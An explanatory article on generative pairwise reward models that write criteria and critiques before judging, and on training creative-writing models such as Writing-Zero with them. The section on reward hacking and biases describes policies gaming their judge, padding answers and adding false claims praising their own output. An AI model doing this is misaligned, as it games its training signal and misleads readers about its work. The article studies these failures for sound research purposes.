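# Generative Pairwise Reward Models That Critique Before Judging, and Their Use in Training Creative Writing

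## Reward models, and why creative writing is hard to reward

A generative pairwise reward model is a language model that reads two answers to the same prompt, writes out criteria and a critique, and then picks the better answer. Developers use its verdicts to train a second language model on tasks where no program can check the result, such as writing fiction, poetry or a farewell card. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and the model that rates or compares its answers is called the *reward model*, or *judge*. Older judges output one number per answer. Two 2024 papers argued for judges that generate text instead, and later experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the written critique helps.

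### Training a language model from a reward

Pretraining teaches a language model little beyond predicting the next token (a word or part of one). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B before any further training. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, a gambling law and the calendar of 2009.

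Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts together with good answers, and adjust the model so that each token of those answers becomes more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss to minimise is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning applies the pretraining objective to better text. Its training data contains only good answers, so it doesn't show the model which answers are better than others or what to avoid. Reinforcement learning provides this information through scores. The policy writes an answer, a program or a judge scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable.

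In mathematics, a few lines of code can compute the reward. The code compares the policy's answer with a known correct answer and gives 1 if they are equivalent and 0 otherwise, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes. For programming tasks, the checker runs the program the policy wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero using only rules of this kind, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since extended. For the later model, R1, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a second stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, in which the developers added rewards from a model of human preferences.

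Rules work when the reference answer has a tidy structure, which is why research on checkable rewards has mostly covered maths word problems, code and logic puzzles, as *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) observes. Most of what people ask for is more open-ended. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI sorted the prompts that customers had sent to early versions of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 57% were open-ended generation and brainstorming, and about 18% were classification and question answering. One sample prompt was a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home.

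A program can confirm that the story includes a bear and a seal, and it can count the words, but it can't tell a charming version from a dull one. There is also no reference story to compare it with, since many different stories would fit the request and resembling one of them doesn't show that a story is good. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts creative writing at the far end of a spectrum that starts with maths and code and passes through question answering with loosely structured answers. At that end, developers have to rely on preference. A reader can compare two bear stories and pick one, even if she would struggle to defend the choice, and developers can train a judge on enough of these picks.

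### The scalar reward model

The usual judge is a scalar reward model. Its developers take a language model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning and add a layer that turns its final internal state into one number, $r(x, y)$. The training data are pairs in which a person preferred one answer, $y_w$, to another, $y_l$. To link scores to choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

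$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then minimises, on average over the pairs,

$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the judge gives one bear story 2.0 and another 1.2. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so the judge predicts that readers would choose the first story 69 times in 100. If the reader in the data chose the first story, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, about 0.37, and the update pushes the scores a little further apart. If she chose the second, the loss is 1.17, and the update pushes the scores closer together, more than twice as strongly.

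The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 101.2 would give the same 0.69. Ouyang and colleagues had to set a zero point manually by shifting all scores so that the answers written by their labelers averaged zero. A reward of 2.0 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

Reward models of this kind are moderately accurate. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups, and tested them on the fifth. Before any policy had begun to train against them, the models correctly predicted 69.6% of the unseen group's choices, compared with 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data.

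### How a score becomes an update

The algorithm that recurs in this field is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that an answer counts as good only if it beats the estimate. GRPO drops that network. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt, the *rollout group*, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is

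$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four bear stories score 2.0, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.2, the mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is about 0.64, so the advantages are +1.41, +0.16, −0.16 and −1.41. Each token in a story receives that story's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the top story more probable and those of the bottom story less probable, and it has little effect on the two in the middle. To keep the step small, the algorithm clips the change in each token's probability and penalizes Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output has drifted from that of a frozen reference model.

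Dividing by the standard deviation matters more for stories than for arithmetic problems. If the four scores shrink to a tenth of their size (0.20, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.02), the advantages stay exactly the same, so a judge whose scores barely differ pushes the policy as hard as one whose scores differ widely. A checkable reward mostly avoids this problem. If one answer in four is right, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58, and if all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero. Scalar scores for four stories almost never tie, so training almost always favours some stories over others, even when the differences in score are only noise.

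*DeepSeekMath* trained its model with a learned reward model, sampling 64 answers per question, and the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The paper argues for comparing answers within a group because reward models are trained on comparisons between answers to the same question. The same argument applies to writing, and it suggests that if all the useful information lies in comparisons, the judge could compare answers directly.

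### Pointwise or pairwise, verdict or critique

A *pointwise* judge evaluates one answer at a time, while a *pairwise* judge compares two answers to the same prompt. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, gives a typical output for each: "The score of this response is 3 out of 5" and "Response 1 is better than Response 2". Judges also differ in how much they write. A *verdict-only* judge outputs only its decision, while a *critique-first* judge writes its reasoning before the decision. Two papers from 2024 together tried all four combinations.

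In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) scored answers pointwise, or one at a time. They trained a language model to answer "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and used the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. In a second version, the model first wrote a step-by-step check. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) did the same for pairs of answers. Their model output a token for the better answer, with or without reasoning first.

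| | Verdict-only | Critique-first |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Zhang and colleagues: probability of "Yes" | Zhang and colleagues: step-by-step check, then "Yes" or "No" |
| Pairwise | Mahan and colleagues: a token for the better answer | Mahan and colleagues: reasoning, then the token |

One example from the Google paper shows why people expected the reasoning to help. In a school problem, two streaming services normally cost $10 a month *each*, with 20% off for the bundle. The candidate solution overlooked "each" and priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16. A scalar judge gave this solution a score of 0.999 for correctness. The critique-first judge recomputed the step, found the error and gave it 0.0015. A verdict-only judge has to decide in a single token, whereas a judge that writes a critique can work through the problem first and use each line when it reaches the verdict. Developers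 can also sample many critiques and average the verdicts, which reduces the effect of a mistake in any one of them. People can also read a critique to see the reasoning behind a verdict, which a score alone doesn't show.

Critiquing before judging improved results in mathematics, though the size of the gain depends on the comparison. Zhang and colleagues measured it with Best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the judge picks one. Their critique-first judge raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. On harder mathematical topics, it beat a scalar judge by 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. The training method also depended on having correct answers. A model wrote the training critiques while seeing a correct solution, and the researchers then discarded every critique that reached the wrong verdict. Without the correct solution, many of the critiques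 that passed this filter were poor, because a guess between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time. A guess between two stories is also right half the time, and there is no correct story to show the model writing the critiques.

Mahan and colleagues came closer to the situation in writing, since they trained on preferences over answers to general instructions. Their base model, with 8 billion parameters and no training as a judge, agreed with the preference labels 52.25% of the time when it gave only a verdict, barely better than chance. With reasoning, it reached 67.75%. After training, most of that advantage disappeared, and the scalar judge, the verdict-only judge and the best critique-first judge all scored around 73 to 74%. The critique helped on unfamiliar material. On RewardBench, a general test for reward models, the critique-first judge scored 81.9% and the verdict-only judge 78.9%.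 That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the critique, because the reported score is a majority vote over 32 samples, and the voting alone added 3.8 points.

A pairwise judge compares answers, but GRPO requires a numerical reward for each one. Mahan and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry formula can be inverted to turn preferences into reward differences. If the judge prefers an answer to some reference answer with probability $p$, the difference in reward is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so a probability of 0.69 gives back the 0.8 of the worked pair. However, the judge's preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. It can prefer story A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle that no set of scalar scores can reproduce. It is hard to know from the verdicts alone whether such a cycle reflects something true about taste or just an unsteady judge. The number of judgements is also a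 serious problem. Comparing every pair takes 6 judgements for a group of four and 2,016 for a group of 64, where a pointwise judge needs 4 and 64.

### Reward hacking and three biases

Lambert calls the reward in preference training at best a proxy for the real objective, and training optimizes that proxy. In *reward hacking*, the policy raises its reward by exploiting weaknesses in the judge, without writing any better. For example, if the judge's training data came from a forum where sad endings got the most votes, the policy would soon kill off a grandparent at the end of every story. Its scores would rise even as readers tired of the ending. The penalty on drift slows this down, which is why Ouyang and colleagues used one, but it penalizes good changes as much as bad ones.

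*Length bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of quality. For example, when a user asks for two lines for a farewell card, a biased judge may choose four paragraphs about shared journeys over two warm lines. Writing a critique first does not always prevent this. Mahan and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer names a dolphin and a shark, and the other lists three animals. An untrained critique-first judge considered helpfulness, depth and level of detail, then chose the list of three because it was more detailed. Its critique mostly supplied reasons for the bias. Their trained judge accounted for the user's request for only two animals.

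*Over-explanation* is text that a policy adds to justify or praise its own answer. For example, a policy asked for a haiku might add a paragraph praising the poem for following the five-seven-five syllable pattern, even though the second line has eight syllables. Jia and colleagues report over-explanation in creative-writing models trained from human preferences, including cases where the added text makes false claims about the answer. Over-explanation overlaps with length bias, but a word limit would not remove it, because a single sentence of self-praise can sway a judge that accepts the claim without checking it.

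*Position bias* is a tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. When Jia and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score pairs of writing samples, with each pair in both orders, it gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. Only pairwise judges can have this bias. If the order is random, it is probably the least harmful of the biases in training, because it adds noise without favouring any style. Length bias, by contrast, favours longer answers in every comparison, so the policy can keep lengthening its answers for thousands of updates.

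### Why a more accurate judge may not train a better writer

*Static accuracy* is how often a judge agrees with the labels on a fixed set of answer pairs. *Downstream quality* is how well the policy writes after training on that judge's verdicts. Static accuracy is easier to measure, but it may not predict downstream quality.

Two hypothetical judges that are each right on 800 of 1,000 test pairs of stories can have very different effects in training. The first judge's 200 errors follow no pattern, so they roughly cancel out. The second judge's errors all favour stories that close with a moral. When a few of the policy's stories happen to end that way, they win, and the next batch contains more of them. After enough updates nearly every story ends with a moral, and the judge's 80% accuracy no longer applies because it was measured on a different kind of story.

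Even without a bias of this kind, the fixed test pairs differ from the pairs a judge compares during training. A test set may hold stories by different people, with a clear gap in quality between them. A rollout group holds several attempts by one model at one prompt, and these are often very similar. A judge that is good at telling a strong story from a weak one may do no better than chance on them. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) measures agreement on human-written pairs separately from agreement on the policy's changing output. In its creative-writing experiments, the judges with higher accuracy on fixed pairs often trained the weaker writers.

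Downstream quality is expensive to measure because each judge under comparison requires a full training run, followed by an evaluation of the finished writing. If another model does the evaluation, its biases affect the result. Neither of the 2024 papers measured downstream quality in this way. Zhang and colleagues used their judges to select among finished solutions and left reinforcement learning to later work. Mahan and colleagues reported accuracy on fixed pairs and listed reward hacking among the topics still to investigate.

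## Writing-Zero's judge: criteria, critique, then two scores

The judge behind Writing-Zero is a pairwise, critique-first reward model for Chinese creative writing. It reads a request and two answers, writes criteria for that request, compares the answers on those criteria, and then gives each answer a score from 0 to 10. Jia and colleagues at Alibaba adapted the method from DeepSeek-GRM, a general-purpose judge that researchers at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University published earlier in 2025.

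### DeepSeek-GRM and self-principled critique tuning

A scalar reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, whereas a judge that writes text can produce a different critique on each attempt. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out to train a judge that would improve as much as possible with repeated attempts.

For each request, DeepSeek-GRM first writes *principles*, or standards for judging the answers, then writes a critique and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10. One request in the paper asks for revision notes for a behavioural neuroscience exam, with explanations in analogies or metaphors. The judge gave 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage of the course, 20% to clarity and 20% to how engaging the notes were. It scored the two sets of notes 8 and 9, which agreed with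 the label, while a scalar model preferred the set scored 8. Liu and colleagues call their judge pointwise because each answer gets its own score, but it reads all the answers together, so in practice it compares them.

A model doesn't always judge better when it writes its own principles. On the harder conversations in RewardBench, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 76.1% of the time without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. The researchers then had GPT-4o write principles and scores four times for each pair, and kept only the principles that had led to the right verdict. With those, its accuracy rose to 77.8%. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model from Google, went from 59.1% to 64.0% with its own principles and 68.0% with the filtered ones. The filter used the labels of the test pairs, so the 77.8% and 68.0% figures show how much principles can help when whoever selects them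 already knows which answer is better.

*Self-principled critique tuning* is the researchers' method for teaching a judge to write good principles without that help. It has two stages, and the first is rejection sampling. An existing model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judges each labelled example three times. The researchers discard judgements that contradict the label, and they drop the example if all three judgements are right, because it is too easy. They also sample one judgement with the correct verdict in the prompt as a hint, though some of these critiques skip the reasoning and go straight to that verdict. The researchers then fine-tune Gemma 2 27B on 186,000 of these judgements and about 1.07 million examples of general instructions.

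In the second stage, the judge learns from its own attempts through GRPO. It writes four judgements of each example, and each judgement gets a reward of +1 if it scores the best answer highest and −1 otherwise. The reward depends only on the final scores, so a muddled critique that ends with the right scores gets the same reward as a careful one. Training therefore improves the principles and critiques only to the extent that they affect the scores.

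Liu and colleagues combine several judgements by adding up the scores. In one example, two JavaScript functions should generate a number sequence, but only the second is correct. The first critique identified a fault in both functions and gave each an 8. The other two critiques, written with the functions in reverse order, gave the correct function 9 and 10 and the faulty one 5 and 7, so the correct function wins by 27 to 20. The researchers also trained a *meta reward model*, a scalar model that predicts whether a critique's verdict is right. It rated the tied critique −15.8 and the others 1.3 and 1.7. In the filtered version of the vote, only the top-rated half of the critiques count.

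The researchers compared DeepSeek-GRM with a scalar judge on four benchmarks, building both from Gemma 2 27B. RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, while RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness. PPE Preference contains crowdsourced human choices, and PPE Correctness contains tasks with checkable answers. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
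|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

GPT-4o averaged 71.3% on the same benchmarks. Removing the step in which DeepSeek-GRM writes principles lowered its single-judgement average from 69.9% to 67.5%. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27-billion-parameter judge scored 88.5%, about the same as one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version (88.4%). However, the larger judge had much less training, with 50,000 sampled judgements and no reinforcement learning.

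The scalar model was better at predicting human choices and at checkable tasks. It did worse than DeepSeek-GRM mainly on RMB, largely because of the harmlessness comparisons. On RMB, it picked the more helpful of two answers 83.0% of the time, compared with 80.5% for DeepSeek-GRM, but it picked the less harmful answer only 51.0% of the time, compared with 76.1%. Few requests for a poem or a story involve safety, so these results give little reason to expect that a judge of this kind would beat a scalar model on creative writing. Liu and colleagues also left training a policy on the judge's scores to future work, and they warned that generative judges are much slower than scalar ones.

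### Filtering 200,000 preferences down to 10,000 pairs

Jia and colleagues narrowed the method by using the judge only for writing that has no checkable answer and giving it exactly two responses at a time. They found that using pairs made training simpler and comparisons more accurate, because no other responses interfered with the comparison. They started with Qwen3-32B-Base, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters that had only been pretrained.

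The team started with about 200,000 in-house preference pairs, of which about 30,000 concerned writing. They trained a scalar reward model on all the pairs, then used it to score both answers in each writing pair. They kept the roughly 10,000 writing pairs in which the preferred answer scored high and led by a wide margin.

This is a sensible way to remove mistaken labels, because the scores from a broadly trained scalar model will often contradict them. But it also means the scalar model's biases affect which pairs the generative judge learns from. If the scalar model scores long answers too highly, pairs in which the longer answer won are more likely to pass the filter. The filter also removes pairs that are close in quality, which are likely to be common in a rollout group.

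### The template and what it asks for

The judge works from a fixed prompt in Chinese, which takes it through five steps:

1. Decide what kind of request this is, for example creative writing, a factual question or everyday conversation.
2. Write specific criteria for this request, each with a scale from 1 to 10.
3. Compare the two answers on the general criteria in the prompt and on the specific ones.
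4. Give every criterion a weight, so that the weights add up to 100%.
5. Score each answer on each criterion and calculate the weighted averages.

The prompt contains four general criteria: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. If either answer does badly on harmlessness, the judge must increase that criterion's weight. None of the four concerns imagery, voice, rhythm, character or surprise. Usefulness suits a poem especially badly, since its top band requires "comprehensive and accurate information". Any literary standard therefore has to come from the criteria the judge writes in the second step, and the judge sets its weight in the fourth.

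Jia and colleagues print one complete judgement. The user asks for an essay of at least 800 characters reflecting on a story about two ants that want to get over a wall to find food. One climbs, falls and climbs again, while the other looks around, walks past the end of the wall and eats. The first essay discusses perseverance and wisdom, referring to the ants throughout. The second argues that the process matters more than the result and never mentions the ants. The judge wrote its own six criteria and scored the essays as follows.

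| Criterion | Source | Weight | First essay | Second essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Prompt | 15% | 10 | 2 |
| Usefulness | Prompt | 15% | 9 | 3 |
| Relevance | Prompt | 15% | 10 | 4 |
| Harmlessness | Prompt | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Understanding of the theme | Judge | 15% | 10 | 3 |
| Presentation of the argument | Judge | 8% | 9 | 6 |
| Richness of support | Judge | 10% | 9 | 5 |
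| Language | Judge | 12% | 9 | 6 |
| Meeting the requirements of the task | Judge | none | 10 | 4 |
| Originality | Judge | none | 8 | 6 |
| **Judge's total** | | 100% | 9.54 | 4.5 |

The verdict is easy to accept, since the second essay ignored the story, but the judge's scoring is less reassuring. The general criteria carry 55% of the weight and account for 3 of the 5 points between the essays. The second essay lost marks under instructions, usefulness, relevance and theme for leaving out the ants, so one fault counted four times. The judge scored originality but gave it no weight, so a much more original essay would have gained nothing. It also made a small mistake in adding up the first essay's weighted scores, which total 9.55.

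If both essays had used the ants, the general criteria would have come out nearly even, and the judge's own criteria would have decided the result. Of these, Language is the closest to literary quality, and it had 12% of the weight. This single example can't show how often originality drops out, because the judge chooses new criteria and weights each time. But the template allows it to happen, because the judge writes the criteria and weights as separate lists.

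### A thousand examples from Claude

A base model has not been trained to follow a template this long, so the team first prepared examples for it to learn from. They took 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs and presented each in both orders, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote criteria, a critique and scores for each of the 2,000 prompts. The team kept a pair only if Claude scored the preferred answer higher in both orders. This left 500 pairs, or 1,000 examples, on which they trained Qwen3-32B-Base for one epoch.

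The two-order rule is a good defence against position bias, which matters because Claude tends to favour the first answer. A judge that always favours the first answer is right in one order and wrong in the other, so none of its pairs would pass. The rule is weaker against lucky guesses, since a judge that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders a quarter of the time.

### The rewards for a correct verdict

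Next, the judge trained with GRPO, as DeepSeek-GRM had. For each pair it wrote a group of critiques, and rules turned the two scores in each critique into a reward. Write $S_c$ for the score it gave to the answer people had chosen and $S_r$ for the score of the rejected answer. With the team's margin threshold of 2, the accuracy reward is

$$R_{\text{acc}} = \begin{cases} \min\left(1, \dfrac{S_c - S_r}{2}\right) & \text{if } S_c > S_r \\ 0 & \text{if } S_c = S_r \\ -1 & \text{if } S_c < S_r \end{cases}$$

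A separate format reward gives +1 if both scores lie between 0 and 10, and −1 otherwise. The scores can have decimals, unlike DeepSeek-GRM's.

If the judge gives the chosen answer 7.4 and the rejected answer 6.6, the difference is 0.8, and dividing by 2 gives a reward of 0.4. With scores of 8.5 and 6.0, the difference is 2.5, which exceeds the threshold, so the reward is the full 1. The team introduced the margin to make the judge more sensitive to small differences, because it had trouble telling similar answers apart.

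Under this rule, a wrong verdict receives the full −1 however small the gap between the two scores. Suppose the judge is right three times in four on a certain type of pair. If it always scores such pairs 0.8 apart, its average reward is 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 1, or 0.05. If it scores them 2 points apart, the average is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.50. Wider gaps earn more at every level of accuracy, so the judge has no incentive to reserve them for pairs it is sure about. It would therefore be risky to interpret a 3-point gap as a sign that one story is much better than another.

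A second adjustment deals with position bias. The training data presents every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first answer half the time. In each batch, the team counted how often the judge preferred the first answer ($N_1$) and the second ($N_2$). For a batch of $B$ judgements, they multiplied the advantage of each correct verdict by

$$w_{\text{first}} = \frac{N_2}{B/2} \qquad \text{or} \qquad w_{\text{second}} = \frac{N_1}{B/2}$$

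depending on which answer the verdict favoured. In a batch of 64 where the first answer wins 40 times and the second 24, correct verdicts for the first answer get a weight of 24/32, or 0.75, and correct verdicts for the second get 40/32, or 1.25. The judge thus learns more from being right in the position it has been neglecting. Incorrect verdicts keep their usual weight.

After learning from Claude's examples, the judge tended to favor the second answer, whereas Claude tended to favor the first. Reinforcement learning brought the average share of verdicts for the second answer close to 50% even without the weights, and the weights made that share vary less between batches. An average of 50% is weak evidence that the judge is reliable, because a judge that chose at random would also reach it. A stricter test would reverse the order of each pair and check whether the judge still picks the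 same answer.

### Why training stopped early

The team filtered the pairs during training, a technique called *dynamic sampling*. At each step, they discarded any pair whose critiques all reached the right verdict or all reached the wrong one. This left only pairs where some critiques succeeded and others failed, so that the judge could learn from the contrast.

As training went on, the judge's critiques of the same pair agreed more and more often. In the later stages, the filter discarded over 95% of prompts, so the judge had to write a full group of long critiques for each of about 20 prompts to find one it could use. The team stopped because training had become too slow, although the judge's accuracy on the test set had not clearly levelled off. Jia and colleagues think the version they later used was probably worse than it could have been.

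We can't tell from the discard rate alone whether the judge was unanimously right or unanimously wrong. It was probably right most of the time, because the scalar model had picked these pairs for their clear winners. If so, the judge had little left to learn from the 10,000 easy pairs, and harder ones might have improved it more than extra computing time.

### Accuracy on writing and on general tests

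Jia and colleagues tested the finished judge on two in-house sets of Chinese writing. The first, with 1,036 pairs, covers essays, workplace copy and literary writing. The second, with 831 pairs, covers everyday writing such as text messages and social media posts. They also tested it on RewardBench and the Chinese part of M-RewardBench, its multilingual version. They compared it with two public scalar models, Skywork-Reward and INF-ORM, their own scalar model, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

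| Judge | Cultural and creative writing | Lifestyle copywriting | RewardBench | M-RewardBench (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house scalar model | 64.7 | 62.8 | 92.9 | 89.4 |
| Pairwise generative judge | 57.5 | 54.8 | 87.4 | 86.1 |
| INF-ORM (70B) | 56.6 | 54.0 | 95.1 | 91.4 |
| Skywork-Reward (27B) | 56.4 | 56.3 | 94.3 | 90.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.0 | 46.8 | 84.2 | 79.7 |

On writing, the generative judge is only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Its lead of about one point over the public scalar models on the first set means little, because with 1,036 pairs chance alone can shift a result by about 3 points in either direction. On the second set, it scores slightly below Skywork-Reward. Claude, which wrote the judge's first examples, is not statistically distinguishable from random guessing on either set.

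The in-house scalar model leads by 7.2 and 8.0 points, too much for chance to explain. Jia and colleagues attribute this to data, since the scalar model was trained on all 200,000 pairs, including the 30,000 about writing, and the generative judge on only the 10,000 left after filtering. This is plausible, but the two judges differ in both data and method, so the figures can't separate the effects. A fair test would train both on the same pairs. The public scalar models beat the generative judge by 6.9 and 7.7 points on RewardBench but are about level with it on writing, which suggests that training on the preferences of Alibaba's own annotators may matter more here than the type of judge.

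The judge trained only on Chinese writing, so its general results, such as 87.4% on RewardBench, are better than one might expect. Some of this ability must come from pretraining, and the template's emphasis on instructions, relevance and harm probably helps too. Those criteria are well suited to finding a wrong or unsafe answer but help less in choosing between two competent birthday messages.

Jia and colleagues trained writing models with both judges. The in-house scalar model had the higher static accuracy, but the training results did not follow that ranking.

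### What eight votes add

Like DeepSeek-GRM, the Alibaba judge can assess the same pair several times. A majority vote over eight critiques raised its accuracy from 57.5% to 59.2% on cultural and creative writing, and from 54.8% to 57.6% on lifestyle copywriting. The scalar model was still more than 5 points ahead on both sets, using one quick pass over each answer instead of eight long critiques per pair.

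These gains are small compared with what independent votes would bring. If each critique had a 57.5% chance of being right, regardless of the others, a majority of eight would be right about 66% of the time, with ties broken at random. The actual figure of 59.2% suggests that the critiques of a pair tend to make the same mistake. The high discard rate in training is further evidence of this, since the judge's critiques had become almost unanimous there. Voting can correct a slip in one critique out of eight, such as a wrong sum or a forgotten criterion, but not a preference that all eight share, such as a bias towards long answers.

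### A judge without judge training

By 2026, much of the same team had moved away from training judges. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that preference labels are too noisy and vague to train a generative judge well, and that training on them can teach the judge shortcuts and weaken its general ability to evaluate. They instead give an unmodified language model a written guideline. The model lists the differences between two answers, writes weighted criteria from them, and gives each criterion a verdict from −2 to 2. The system computes the weighted average outside the model, and every criterion has a weight, which rules out both the slip in the ants example and the loss of originality. In accuracy tests, the system judges every pair in both orders and declares a tie if the verdicts conflict.

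The team tested several judges on about 1,200 Chinese pairs from PPE Preference. DeepSeek-GRM was right on 71.1%, or 72.2% with its meta reward model. RM-R1, another trained generative judge, reached 76.3%, and Writing-Zero's judge reached 82.3%. But its underlying model has 235 billion parameters, against 27 billion for DeepSeek-GRM, so size may explain much of the gap between them.

Comparisons within the new system are more informative, because the underlying model stays the same. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 75.5% when the system wrote its criteria from the request alone, and to 76.2% when it scored each answer on its own. Both results support the design of the earlier Writing-Zero judge, which compares answers in pairs and writes its criteria with both in view. The advantage over scalar models is less certain. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the new system scored 73.5% on these human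 preferences, while a scalar judge built on the same model and trained on 26 million preference pairs scored 76.4%.

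## Training a writer on Writing-Zero's verdicts

Jia and colleagues trained two writers on their judge's verdicts. Writing-Zero starts from Qwen3-32B-Base, the same pretrained model as the judge, and learns to write through reinforcement learning alone. Writing-R1 starts from Writing-SFT, an in-house model that Alibaba had fine-tuned to reason before it answers. For comparison, the team trained the same two starting models with GRPO on the scores of its in-house scalar reward model. The pairwise-trained writers did better on the team's own test, and Writing-Zero padded its answers far less than its scalar-trained counterpart. But the two kinds of training used different algorithms as well as different judges, so it is hard to say which difference produced the improvement.

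### A random answer as the reference

Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers would take 120 judgements. The team's algorithm for turning comparisons into rewards, *Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization* (BRPO), needs about 16. It draws one answer from the rollout group at random and uses it as the reference, and the judge compares every answer in the group with it. If the judge gives answer $i$ the score $S_i$ and gives the reference $S_{\text{ref}}$ in the same critique, the advantage is

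$$A_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\text{ref}} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Unlike GRPO, BRPO doesn't subtract the group's mean or divide by its standard deviation.

Suppose the reference is a bear story that scores 7.0 in each comparison. A story that scores 7.1 and one that scores 9.5 both get +1, while a story that ties with the reference gets −1. Ignoring the margin is probably sensible with this judge, because its training rewarded wide gaps whether or not they were justified. But a trivial difference then moves the policy as much as a large one, which is also GRPO's weakness when scalar scores are close together.

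Jia and colleagues first considered a reference from an earlier step, such as the best answer in the previous group. They rejected it because the policy soon surpasses any old answer during training. Once nearly every new story beats the old one, nearly all of them get +1, and the update no longer distinguishes good stories from weak ones. A reference from the current group improves along with the policy. They also considered ranking the whole group, but thought a consistent ranking would require an extra pointwise reward model.

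A random reference can still be a bad one. If it is the best story in the group, everything loses to it, and if it is the worst, everything else wins. BRPO therefore discards a prompt when the advantages are too lopsided, that is, when

$$\frac{\left|\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\right|}{G} > 0.6$$

where $G$ is the size of the group.

### Whether the advantages average zero

Jia and colleagues leave out normalization because, they claim, BRPO's advantages have an expected value of zero, but they give no derivation. The claim can be checked on a group of 16 stories that the judge ranks from best to worst, without ties or contradictions. The figures in this example are calculated from the formulas and do not appear in the paper.

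If $k$ stories beat the reference, they get +1 each. The other $16-k$ get −1 each, including the reference itself, because a story can't score higher than an identical copy. The sum is $2k-16$. The table shows the results for some of the 16 possible draws.

| Rank of the reference | Stories that beat it | Sum of advantages | Mean advantage | Passes the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 0 | −16 | −1.00 | No |
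| 4 | 3 | −10 | −0.63 | No |
| 5 | 4 | −8 | −0.50 | Yes |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 0.00 | Yes |
| 13 | 12 | +8 | +0.50 | Yes |
| 14 | 13 | +10 | +0.63 | No |
| 16 (worst) | 15 | +14 | +0.88 | No |

Over all 16 draws, the mean advantage is −1/16, slightly below the claimed zero. The filter keeps only the 9 draws in which between 4 and 12 stories beat the reference. Those counts are symmetrical around 8, so the mean advantage over the 9 draws is exactly zero. The claim therefore holds in this example only after filtering.

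The −1/16 comes entirely from comparing the reference with itself. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) also compares stories with a randomly chosen member of the group, but it removes the offset by giving that member a reward of 0. When Jia and colleagues later describe BRPO in *Open Rubric System*, they compare only the other answers with the reference. The offset is small, though, and a constant shift of this size mostly adds noise to an update without changing its direction.

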